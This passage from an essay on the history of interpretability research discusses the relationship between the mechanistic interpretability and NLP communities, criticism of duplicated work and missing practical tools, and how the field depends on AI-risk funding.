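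Makelov and colleagues cite both Bolukbasi and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues, and the two illusions have different causes, so this is not a rediscovery. It isn't a good example of isolation either, because the two communities engaged with each other. Nanda's side came from the mechanistic community, while Geiger and Christopher Potts, who both co-wrote the reply, had helped develop interchange interventions in NLP. They replied within months and credited Nanda's side with advancing the field.

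### What the second community brought

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document the complaints about rediscovery in detail, also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. The community brought in people, energy and money. Many of these people came from outside NLP and might never have discovered BlackboxNLP. It is unclear whether the community had to be separate to achieve this. If the same people had read more of the earlier work, they might have achieved more, or they might have adopted the older field's questions along with its methods and never studied superposition.

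Even Casper praised some of the results. He thought the circuit for indirect object identification had good ablation tests, and that the analysis of modular addition left little room for doubt. But he complained that such findings had not become tools. In 2023 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that he hadn't seen remarkable progress from that approach since about 2017. He wanted more benchmarks and practical applications, because without them it is hard to tell whether a new insight is useful. If he was right, the choice of problems may have done more harm than the duplicated work. Reading more of the older literature would only partly have helped, since he thought most interpretability research outside AI safety wasn't producing useful tools either.

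Two years later, Potts (2025) was more optimistic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He wrote that the number of success stories was "rising fast", although interpretability researchers were still used to scepticism or outright dismissal.

The growth also made the field more dependent on people whose main concern is AI risk. Some of them already doubt that mechanistic interpretability does much to reduce that risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that if the alignment community turns away from the field, many researchers may leave and some of the money could disappear, but others will continue the work.
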